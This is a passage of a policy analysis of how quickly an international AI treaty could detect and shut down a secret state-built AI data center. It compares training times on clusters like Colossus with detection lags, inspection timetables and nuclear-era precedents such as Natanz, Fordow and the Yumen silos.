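| Computing capacity | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored | 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| Horinger's first building | 19,000 | 37 hours | 5 months |
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
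| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1,475,000 | 28 minutes | 2 days |

Real runs would usually take longer, because new clusters break down often and a developer normally runs many experiments before the main run. The 28 minutes for Colossus 2 is purely theoretical, because nobody could usefully divide such a small job among well over a million chips. But a violator could save time by doing the experiments in advance on a smaller cluster and by using 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers.

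The violator could also start using chips before the whole campus was running. Colossus 1 had about 25,000 H100-equivalents running on August 11, 2024, three weeks before it reached 100,000. Those chips alone could have completed 10²⁴ operations, the draft's limit, in 28 hours, and 19 times that many by September 2.

Better training methods shorten the time further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that takes 100,000 chips 29 days now would take about 10 days in a year and about 3 days in two years. This is one reason the draft would also restrict research.

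A state that already had a copy of a capable enough model could run it on the chips immediately, without any training. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought running existing models did not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. Models have become much more capable since then, so a treaty written today could rely less on that assumption.

These times determine how much of the warning has to come before the site starts running:

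required warning time = response time − training time

Response time is the time from identifying the site to shutting it down. If that takes 60 days and the forbidden run takes 29, monitors must identify the site at least 31 days before it starts operating. If the run takes 7 hours, they must identify it almost 60 days before. Under a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, almost all the useful warning about a large campus therefore has to come before it is switched on.

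### The deadlines in the MIRI draft

The draft treaty would start as an agreement between the United States and China, which other countries could join. Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training run above 10²² operations. Further training of models that already existed when the agreement took effect could use at most 10²³ operations.

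| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Declare existing clusters and move them into monitored facilities | 120 days after the agreement takes effect |
| Update the register of clusters | At least every 90 days |
| Give notice before moving AI chips | 14 days |
| Acknowledge another state's concern | 36 hours |
| Provide clarification | 5 days |
| Open a suspect site after the agreement's council orders an inspection | 24 hours |

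None of these is a deadline for finding an undeclared new campus. The closest is a timetable in an appendix for registering clusters that already exist when the agreement takes effect. The next table compares that timetable with the training times that Scher and colleagues calculate. Their training times are about 2.5 times shorter than those above because Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit operations and 50% utilization.

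| H100-equivalents in cluster | Days needed for 10²⁴ operations | Registration deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 731 | Year 2 |

For every cluster size except the largest, the deadline falls just before the cluster could finish a banned run. If the same rule applied to new construction, monitors would have less than three hours to find a campus with 100,000 chips after it first operated, so they would have to find it beforehand.

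The draft gives inconsistent deadlines. The main text allows 120 days for all clusters, while the appendix allows two years for those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. A commentary on the main text suggests another possible schedule, with 10 days for clusters above 100,000 and a further 30 days for those above 10,000. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses that need more study.

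The largest clusters could be registered on the first day only if governments had already located them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centers as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that locating the large ones could take days or weeks. They may be right, but they don't support these estimates with dated examples.

The draft relies more on tracking chips than on spotting buildings to catch new sites. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, so a builder who used tracked chips would have to reveal the destination at least two weeks before moving them. A secret campus would need chips from outside the system. That supply could be large, since Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough to fill another Colossus 1 as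 it stood in September 2024.

### Other proposals and what they count as early

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) want monitors to detect a violation before the violator gains "any meaningful unauthorized advantage" in AI development. They don't convert this into a number of days. The principle is sensible, but negotiators would have to agree on what counts as a meaningful advantage before anyone could calculate a deadline.

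Wasil and colleagues propose that monitors look for unauthorized data centers under construction as well as those in operation. The MIRI draft regulates clusters of chips, so a state could argue that an undeclared building with no chips in it broke no rule. If a treaty instead required states to declare construction, monitors could raise a violation months before the first rack arrived.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* addresses projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Its summary lists hidden data centers among the things monitors must rule out but sets no deadline for finding them. A large campus could do the same work much faster. For example, 100,000 chips can do in four and a half days the computing that takes 5,000 chips 90 days. A monitoring system designed around projects lasting months could therefore be too slow for a large campus.

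*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2026 as a recommendation, takes a much more relaxed view of secret projects. In it, the United States and China track down nearly all existing chips and put them in data centers that both can audit. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo, write that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centers that states could declare.

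Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, describes the group's supplement on covert projects. The group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of chips, and calculates that a state training AI on the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The plan bases the agreement's required length on that figure. The post mentions no deadline for finding the hidden chips.

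A hidden share of 1.5% would still be large in absolute terms. The world had roughly 15 million H100-equivalents in November 2025, so 1.5% would be about 225,000. If they were all at one site, they could complete 10²⁴ operations in about 3 hours and 10²⁶ in about 13 days.

The 3 hours is the time needed to break the MIRI draft's limit, while the decade is the time needed to overtake everyone else. Under the MIRI draft, legal AI development largely stops, so a secret project could move ahead of it with a fairly modest run. Under Plan A, legal projects keep improving with far more chips, and a secret project has to catch up with them.

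The decade is the less certain of the two figures because it depends on a forecast of how quickly a small secret project could improve its AI. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that better chips and methods could eventually let someone train a dangerous model on hardware the size of a university cluster. No agreement of this kind would work then. But breaking a limit doesn't necessarily put anyone in danger, and Scher and colleagues set theirs low partly to leave a safety margin.

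### The nuclear precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has faced the same problem for decades. It checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and it sets its detection deadlines, called timeliness goals, according to how quickly a state could turn each type of material into bomb parts. The goals apply to a "significant quantity" of material, roughly the amount needed for one bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium.

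| Material | Time to convert into bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of these, such as plutonium oxide | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA assumes that the violator has prepared everything else, including the conversion plant and the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. An AI treaty could similarly assume that the violator has the software, data and staff ready before the chips start running. The training-time formula would then serve the same purpose as the conversion times. The goals also affect how often IAEA inspectors need to visit. A goal of a few hours would make periodic visits useless for a large AI campus, which helps explain why the MIRI draft calls for continuous monitoring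 at declared sites.

The table also shows that the IAEA tolerates some late detection. A state that diverted plutonium metal could have its bomb parts ready about three weeks before the one-month deadline. This presumably reflects what inspectors can manage in practice, and an AI treaty might make a similar compromise. Late detection would be harder to correct with AI, because a violator can copy a finished model to other computers before anyone reaches the campus, whereas governments may still be able to recover stolen plutonium.

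The comparison is also weaker because the IAEA's timeliness goals apply to material that a state has declared and inspectors have measured. The closest equivalent is the misuse of chips at a declared campus. A secret campus is more like a secret enrichment plant, and the goals set no deadline for finding one. The IAEA does allow itself longer deadlines in countries where it has concluded there are no secret nuclear activities.

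A treaty body would have to revise its deadlines regularly, because the computing needed for a dangerous AI is uncertain and falling, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body tighten the training limits and the size threshold for clusters immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

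The IAEA's rules on new facilities may be a more useful model than its timeliness goals. States originally had to submit design information for a new nuclear plant at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 1992, the IAEA's governing board asked them to report a plant as soon as they decided to build it. Even the older rule would be demanding for AI. The first rack probably reached Colossus 1 around July 3, 2024, so a 180-day rule would have required xAI to declare the site by January 5, more than three months before the first visible work. A state that missed the deadline would be in violation before it installed any chips.

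### From suspicion to shutdown

After finding a suspicious building, monitors have to confirm that it is probably an AI data center. If they need a new satellite image, clouds might delay it by about a week on average, as in the earlier example. Monitors then need access to the site, for which the Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed timetable.

| Step | MIRI draft | Chemical Weapons Convention |
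|---|---|---|
| Answer a request for clarification | 5 days | 10 days |
| Decide whether to inspect | No deadline | 12 hours to block an inspection |
| Give inspectors access | 24 hours | 5 days, with the minimum notice |
| Carry out the inspection | No limit | 3.5 days, unless both sides extend it |

The five days in the convention's column are 12 hours' notice plus up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site. The whole sequence takes up to 18.5 days, or 8.5 if the accusing state skips the request for clarification. If an inspection under the MIRI draft also took 3.5 days and the council decided immediately, the draft's sequence would take 9.5 days.

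The decision to inspect is the weakest point in the MIRI timetable. The proposed council can order a challenge inspection only by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, allows 96 hours for a vote and requires inspectors to arrive within six days of the request. Wasil and colleagues note that an inspection under that treaty could cover up to 1,000 square kilometers, which would help if monitors knew only roughly where a campus was.

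The MIRI draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. The test region around Dubai had more than 250 large construction sites over eight years, so monitors could not inspect every site that looked suspicious and would first have to spend time narrowing down the candidates.

Inspections have sometimes taken far longer than any of these timetables allow. An Iranian opposition group revealed the secret enrichment plant at Natanz on August 14, 2002, and the head of the IAEA first visited 191 days later, on February 21, 2003. In February 1993, the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea. The government refused and announced the following month that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

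The table shows how much warning each timetable would require for a secret campus with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization. It excludes the time needed to confirm the site and shut it down.

| Timetable | Days from complaint or disclosure to inspection | Warning needed for a 10²⁴ run | Warning needed for a 10²⁶ run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, with an immediate decision | 9.5 | 9 days | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 18.5 | 18 days | None |
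| Natanz (first visit) | 191 | 191 days | 162 days |

"None" means that inspectors could finish before the run did, even if monitors found the site on the day the run started. A campus as large as Colossus 2 could complete 10²⁶ operations in two days, so monitors would need to find it about 8 days before the run started under the MIRI timetable and about 17 days before under the convention's.

After an inspection, treaty members would still have to get any illegal chips turned off. The MIRI draft lists sanctions, cyberattacks and military strikes as possible responses, with force as a last resort, but gives no timetable for them. Past responses to nuclear programs have varied widely in speed. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea five days after its first nuclear test in October 2006, but the country already had a working device by then. The Council first imposed sanctions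 on Iran in December 2006, more than four years after the Natanz disclosure. Scher and colleagues suggest that treaty members could build remote shutdown switches into their declared clusters. These could cut the response time to minutes at those sites, but a violator would be unlikely to install one at a secret campus.

If confirming the site took a week and governments needed a month after the inspection to force a shutdown, the response would take about seven to eight weeks with the two treaty timetables. Under a 10²⁴ limit, monitors would need nearly all of that time before the site began operating. If access took as long as it did at Natanz, they would need more than seven months.

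## Whether a build of a few months would outrun detection

Monitors of an AI treaty succeed if they find a secret campus, confirm what it is and get it shut down before its owner finishes a forbidden job. Counting everything from the first day of work at the site gives a simple sum:

time to spare = build time + time to a serious violation − detection lag − confirmation time − response time

The first two terms are the time the violator needs, and the other three are the time everyone else needs to stop it. Confirmation time runs from finding the site to establishing that it breaks the agreement. Response time runs from confirmation to turning off the chips. In the previous section, response time also included confirmation. A negative result means the violator finishes first.

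### Three builds compared

Suppose a state secretly builds a campus with 100,000 H100s, as many as Colossus 1 had in September 2024, and takes 122 days, the time xAI reported for Colossus 1. It then starts a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which takes 29 days, so the run ends 151 days after construction starts. We assume that other governments need 30 days to confirm the violation and 60 to end it, which is somewhat slower than treaty timetables on paper and much faster than the response to Natanz. To stop the run before it finishes, monitors have to find the site within 151 − 30 − 60 = 61 days of the start of construction, by which point it is half built.

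A conversion like Colossus 2 leaves more time for detection. Colossus 2 took 233 days to get its first cluster running, and that cluster could finish the same run in about 10 days, so the longest tolerable lag is 153 days. For a campus with 100,000 H100s that takes two years to build, the longest tolerable lag is 669 days. Two years is well within the range of times Epoch AI found large campuses take to reach a gigawatt.

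The table shows the days to spare for each build. The 30-day and 90-day lags are illustrative, and the others come from cases described earlier.

| Detection lag | Colossus-like build (122 days) | Conversion (233 days) | Two-year campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days (Colossus 2, announced) | 54 | 146 | 662 |
| 30 days | 31 | 123 | 639 |
| 42 days (Colossus 1, announced) | 19 | 111 | 627 |
| 90 days | −29 | 63 | 579 |
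| 140 days (Colossus 2, if found only through the power plant purchase) | −79 | 13 | 529 |
| 8 months (upper limit on the median for American campuses on open land) | −182 | −90 | 426 |
| 31 months (Fayetteville, as an AI campus) | −879 | −787 | −271 |

Analysts would detect the two-year campus before it was finished at every lag except Fayetteville's. They would detect the Colossus-like build in time only if the lag were a few weeks, and both of the observed lags that short began with an announcement.

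A stricter treaty would leave less time to detect a fast build. If the limit is 10²⁴ operations, the run takes 7 hours instead of 29 days, so the longest tolerable detection lag for the Colossus-like build falls from 61 days to 32. Even the 42-day lag at Colossus 1 would then be ten days too long.

The result is just as sensitive to the assumed times for confirmation and response. If these totaled 45 days instead of 90, monitors could take 106 days to find the site. If confirmation alone took 191 days, as long as it took inspectors to first visit Natanz, monitors would be 100 days late even if they noticed the site the day construction began.

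A negative result doesn't show how much the violator gains. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, roughly estimated the largest clandestine nuclear stockpile or production effort that might escape notice. The equivalent for AI is the amount of computing a secret campus completes before it is shut down. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day. With a 42-day lag, the Colossus-like campus would run for 10 days and complete 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. With a 90-day lag, it would run for 58 days and complete 2 × 10²⁶, twice the planned run.

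Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that finding a forbidden run after the owner has trained and copied the model gives "information, not a warning."

A slow build helps monitors only if they become suspicious early. At Stargate Abilene, the chillers were in place 90 days before the first building started running. A monitor who waited for them would have had 90 + 29 − 90 = 29 days to spare, even though the build took 16 months. At Colossus 2, the chillers were visible 41 days before the first chips ran, so a monitor who waited for them would have been 39 days late.

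### Why detection could be slower under a treaty

A government breaking a treaty would not make announcements like those behind the 7-day and 42-day lags. The undeclared gas turbines at Colossus 1 may be a better guide. By the earlier estimate, the turbines added later stood for about 100 days on average before anyone photographed them. With a 100-day lag, monitors would be 39 days late in detecting the Colossus-like build.

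Monitors also can't assume nobody would attempt a secret project. In the scenario behind Plan A, the AI Futures Project puts such a project's chance of staying hidden and progressing fast enough at less than 10%, and concludes it wouldn't be worth attempting. A reader on the group's blog objected that a state might cheat anyway, because the agreement would slow its rival whether or not the secret project succeeded. The objection has some merit, but it leaves out what the cheating state would lose if caught.

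It is uncertain how well satellites would detect data centers that a state is trying to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that monitors could not rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although sites at the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide. It expects satellites to detect most sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 megawatts) if they are not concealed.

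That threshold is based on a single test. The researcher Joshua Clymer built an image classifier that recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. But the largest of those four was only 3.2 megawatts, so the real threshold could be well under 10. The result also doesn't show how early in construction the classifier would have recognized each site, which matters more for a fast build.

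Smaller sites are harder to recognize because their cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or an office building, but they take longer to do the same work. With 10,000 H100s, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 289 days, and monitors could take 321 days to find the site even if it was built in 122 days. The same site would reach a limit of 10²⁴ operations in under three days. A low limit therefore makes small sites much more attractive to a violator, who could use a less visible site with almost no delay.

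A state might also train one model across several small, linked sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives this as one reason not to depend on finding secret data centers. But each extra site gives monitors another chance to detect the project. If they had a 20% chance of finding each of ten sites in time, and the chances were independent, they would find at least one 89% of the time. In practice the chances would not be fully independent, because the same agency would probably hide all ten the same way.

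Since the 1960s, intelligence agencies have underestimated a country's nuclear progress ten times as often as they have overestimated it, according to an article in Good Authority, a political science publication. The author adds that large errors may be rare, and that public inquiries reveal failures more often than routine successes.

Agencies can also know about a site and misjudge how far along it is. Arms Control Wonk's *Historical Note on the Jinkouhe Gaseous Diffusion Plant* describes a Chinese uranium enrichment plant that American intelligence was already watching. In 1972, the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the plant was still under construction and would probably be fully operational by late 1974. According to the note, American intelligence missed the start of operations by a wide margin. A similar mistake about an AI campus would delay the response rather than detection,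 since governments are unlikely to act within two months if they think they have six.

### Why detection could be faster under a treaty

Governments have better sources than open-source analysts do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats national intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with staff as three of its main layers of verification, and satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements. By that ranking, the public record in the table comes from the weaker methods. The paper also calls the effectiveness of those three layers unclear. Whistleblowing, for example, depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

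A four-month build needs a large crew to install thousands of servers, along with their cooling and power, and leaves little time to vet the workers. This makes a fast build harder to keep secret, so the detection lag for a fast secret site may not be much longer than for a slow one.

In a 2026 report on managing automated AI research, IFP, an American think tank, urged U.S. intelligence agencies to prioritize learning where foreign competitors keep large quantities of AI chips and how they use them. It suggested combining informants, intercepted communications, satellite and infrared images, and chip supply records, and compared the task to tracking nuclear material. The recommendation implies that the agencies' current coverage falls short of what a treaty would need, though outsiders can't know by how much.

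A treaty that required every large data center to be registered would also make an unregistered one suspicious, whatever its owner said it was for. Today, an unexplained building with a large power supply probably belongs to an ordinary business. At Fayetteville, monitors with a register would not have had to wait 39 months to learn that a data center the public already knew about was for AI.

Preparations may reveal a secret campus before construction starts. At the 2025 price, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion, and most critical electrical equipment takes over a year to arrive. If monitors noticed the purchases 60 days before construction began, the detection lag would be −60 days and the Colossus-like case would leave 121 days to spare. Astral Codex Ten predicts that governments will trace most chips outside the giant data centers through the manufacturers' customer records.

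However, a state could gather what it needed before signing the treaty, which weakens this argument. Turbines and transformers have many legitimate uses, and smugglers may already have brought enough chips into China to fill a Colossus 1. Detection seems likely to be slower if a violator starts with a stockpile, a suitable empty building and power already connected. Early detection looks much more likely for a new campus on open land, built with chips bought after the treaty took effect.

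### Three secret sites from the nuclear age

Governments and independent analysts have found some large projects that states wanted to hide. The table shows how long two Iranian enrichment plants and a Chinese field of missile silos went before they were publicly exposed. The starting dates are approximate.

| Site | Work began | Public exposure | Exposed by | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran | 2001 | August 14, 2002 | Iranian opposition group | 7–19 months |
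| Fordow, Iran | 2006 | September 25, 2009 | American, British and French leaders | 33–45 months |
| Yumen silos, China | March 2020 | June 30, 2021 | Open-source analyst | 15–16 months |

The detection lags for Natanz, Yumen and Fordow are all far longer than the 61 days allowed in the Colossus-like case, and longer than the 153 days allowed for the conversion. The lags for Natanz and Yumen are within the 669 days allowed for a two-year campus, but the lag for Fordow is not.

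At Natanz, late detection still left plenty of time. Iran first fed uranium gas into a centrifuge there on June 25, 2003, 315 days after the site was exposed, and the main plant took several more years to begin enriching. A nuclear program has many slow stages left after construction, whereas a finished AI campus can start a forbidden run the same day.

Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, shows how much later a site can become public than intelligence agencies detect it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later found from satellite images that construction took place between 2002 and 2004 and resumed in 2006. Iran said it decided only in 2007 to put an enrichment plant there. It told the IAEA about the plant four days before President Obama and the British and French leaders exposed it. American officials then said they had known about the site for years.

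The delay at Fordow therefore came partly from uncertainty about what the tunnels were for and partly from a choice about when to disclose the plant. Inspectors were inside within 31 days of the disclosure, almost exactly the confirmation time assumed above. Enrichment began more than two years later.

American officials faced similar doubts about the Israeli reactor at Dimona. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA stated as fact in an estimate of December 8, 1960 that Israel was building a reactor complex near Beersheba. Some in Washington suspected from the start that it was for weapons, but they couldn't prove it. Under an AI treaty, a dispute like this could last many times longer than the 30 days allowed for confirmation.

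Of the three cases, the discovery of the Yumen silo field is the most similar to finding a data center from images alone. Decker Eveleth, then at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, searched commercial satellite images of China's deserts and found about 120 silos under construction in Gansu province. Large inflatable domes hid many of the excavations but also made the field recognizable, because analysts had seen similar domes at a Chinese missile training site.

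Less than four weeks later, the Federation of American Scientists reported a second silo field near Hami, where work had begun in about March 2021, roughly five months earlier. That lag was a third of the one at Yumen. By then, analysts knew what the sites looked like and what terrain to search. AI monitors could expect to improve in the same way after their first find, but even a five-month lag would be too long for the Colossus-like build. Both silo fields were also in open desert, where a repeated pattern is much easier to spot than new equipment at an old factory.

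An AI campus resembles a nuclear reactor more than a centrifuge plant. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (2021) describes centrifuge plants as notoriously hard to detect, because they are small, look like other buildings, use little electricity and need no special cooling. Reactors are much easier to detect. A reactor of about 30 megawatts, the minimum for a small weapons program, is usually recognizable in satellite images, and analysts have discovered several during construction despite efforts to disguise them.

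An AI campus is like a reactor in its need for power and cooling. At about 10 megawatts for every 10,000 H100s, the campus in the Colossus-like case would give off more than three times the heat of that 30-megawatt reactor. During construction, though, a converted warehouse can look as ordinary as a centrifuge plant. The heat makes a finished campus hard to hide for long but does little to help monitors find it in the first 61 days.

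### What would shorten the lag

A rule could require states to register every large data center before breaking ground or converting an existing building. This would remove the delay between seeing a site and having grounds to challenge it, such as the 13 months between clearing and chillers at Abilene. It wouldn't reveal a secret site's location, because a violator would leave the site off the register. The rule could also shorten confirmation, because inspectors would only have to show that the building was an unregistered data center, even if it held no chips yet. If that cut confirmation from 30 days to 10, the tolerable lag in the Colossus-like case would rise from 61 days to 81.

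Routine automated image searches would remove the delay before someone examines an image of a new site, which at Yumen may have been more than a year. The Federal Foreign Office describes software that alerts analysts to changes, so that they look closely only at the places it flags. The office warns that such software needs many training examples and that few warhead storage sites exist. Data centers are much more numerous, so a shortage of examples is less of an obstacle.

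If a clear image took a week to arrive, the software ran weekly and analysts needed two weeks to sort the results, monitors could flag newly cleared land in about four weeks. That would leave 33 days to spare in the Colossus-like case. But analysts would still need a reason to suspect a particular patch of bare ground, so image searches would work best alongside a register. Image searches would help much less with conversions. The first visible work at Colossus 1 was a new road, and no practical system could treat every new road beside a factory as a possible violation.

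Utilities often know about a project months before the public does, so if they reported large power connections, analysts would not have to wait for a substation or cooling equipment to become visible. A 10-megawatt threshold would produce a manageable list. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size worldwide, probably an undercount, and 137 American cryptocurrency mines with similarly steady demand. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 megawatts would raise the number of data centers to between 10,000 and 30,000.

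A violator could keep its site off the list or, like xAI at Colossus 2, run it on gas turbines without a grid connection. Reports from foreign manufacturers of large turbines and transformers would be harder to suppress, and they could arrive before any work started.

Tracking chips made after the treaty takes effect could make it unnecessary to find the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as more reliable than searching for data centers, partly because so few companies make the chips. Inspectors could start by counting chips at declared sites and installing cameras. Later chips could prove their location by how quickly they respond to a set of servers around the world, but only if nobody can extract the secret key that identifies each chip.

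Chip tracking works better for preventing diversion than for detecting it. At Colossus 1, only 19 days reportedly passed between the arrival of the first rack and the start of training. If a violator finished the building first and then diverted 100,000 chips from a declared site, monitors would be 42 days late even if they noticed at once (19 + 29 − 90 = −42). Treating the missing chips as proof of a violation would remove the 30 days of confirmation, but monitors would still be 12 days late. A quarterly count would be slower still. Continuous monitoring that physically stops chips from leaving would avoid the problem.

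Tracking also does nothing about chips that a state hid beforehand. *How to Catch a GPU* roughly estimates that about a million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far might remain unaccounted for after investigators traced the owners of the rest. Searches for buildings would have to focus on sites that could use these chips. This should get easier over time, since the hidden stock could not grow and some chips would fail.

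All four measures would require states to disclose information they would rather keep private. Daley points out that records of chips and power can reveal how quickly a country can expand its computing, where its bottlenecks are and which sites are used for military work. A state that fears spying shares less, so its rivals have more doubt about whether it is complying and ask for more access. Better analysis software can make this worse because it extracts more secrets from the same records.

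Negotiators would also have to agree on the numbers in this calculation. An opponent of a treaty could assume the fastest build and the slowest response to show that no detection system is good enough, while a supporter could use the two-year campus to show that there is more than a year to spare. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgments about how much doubt to accept. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.
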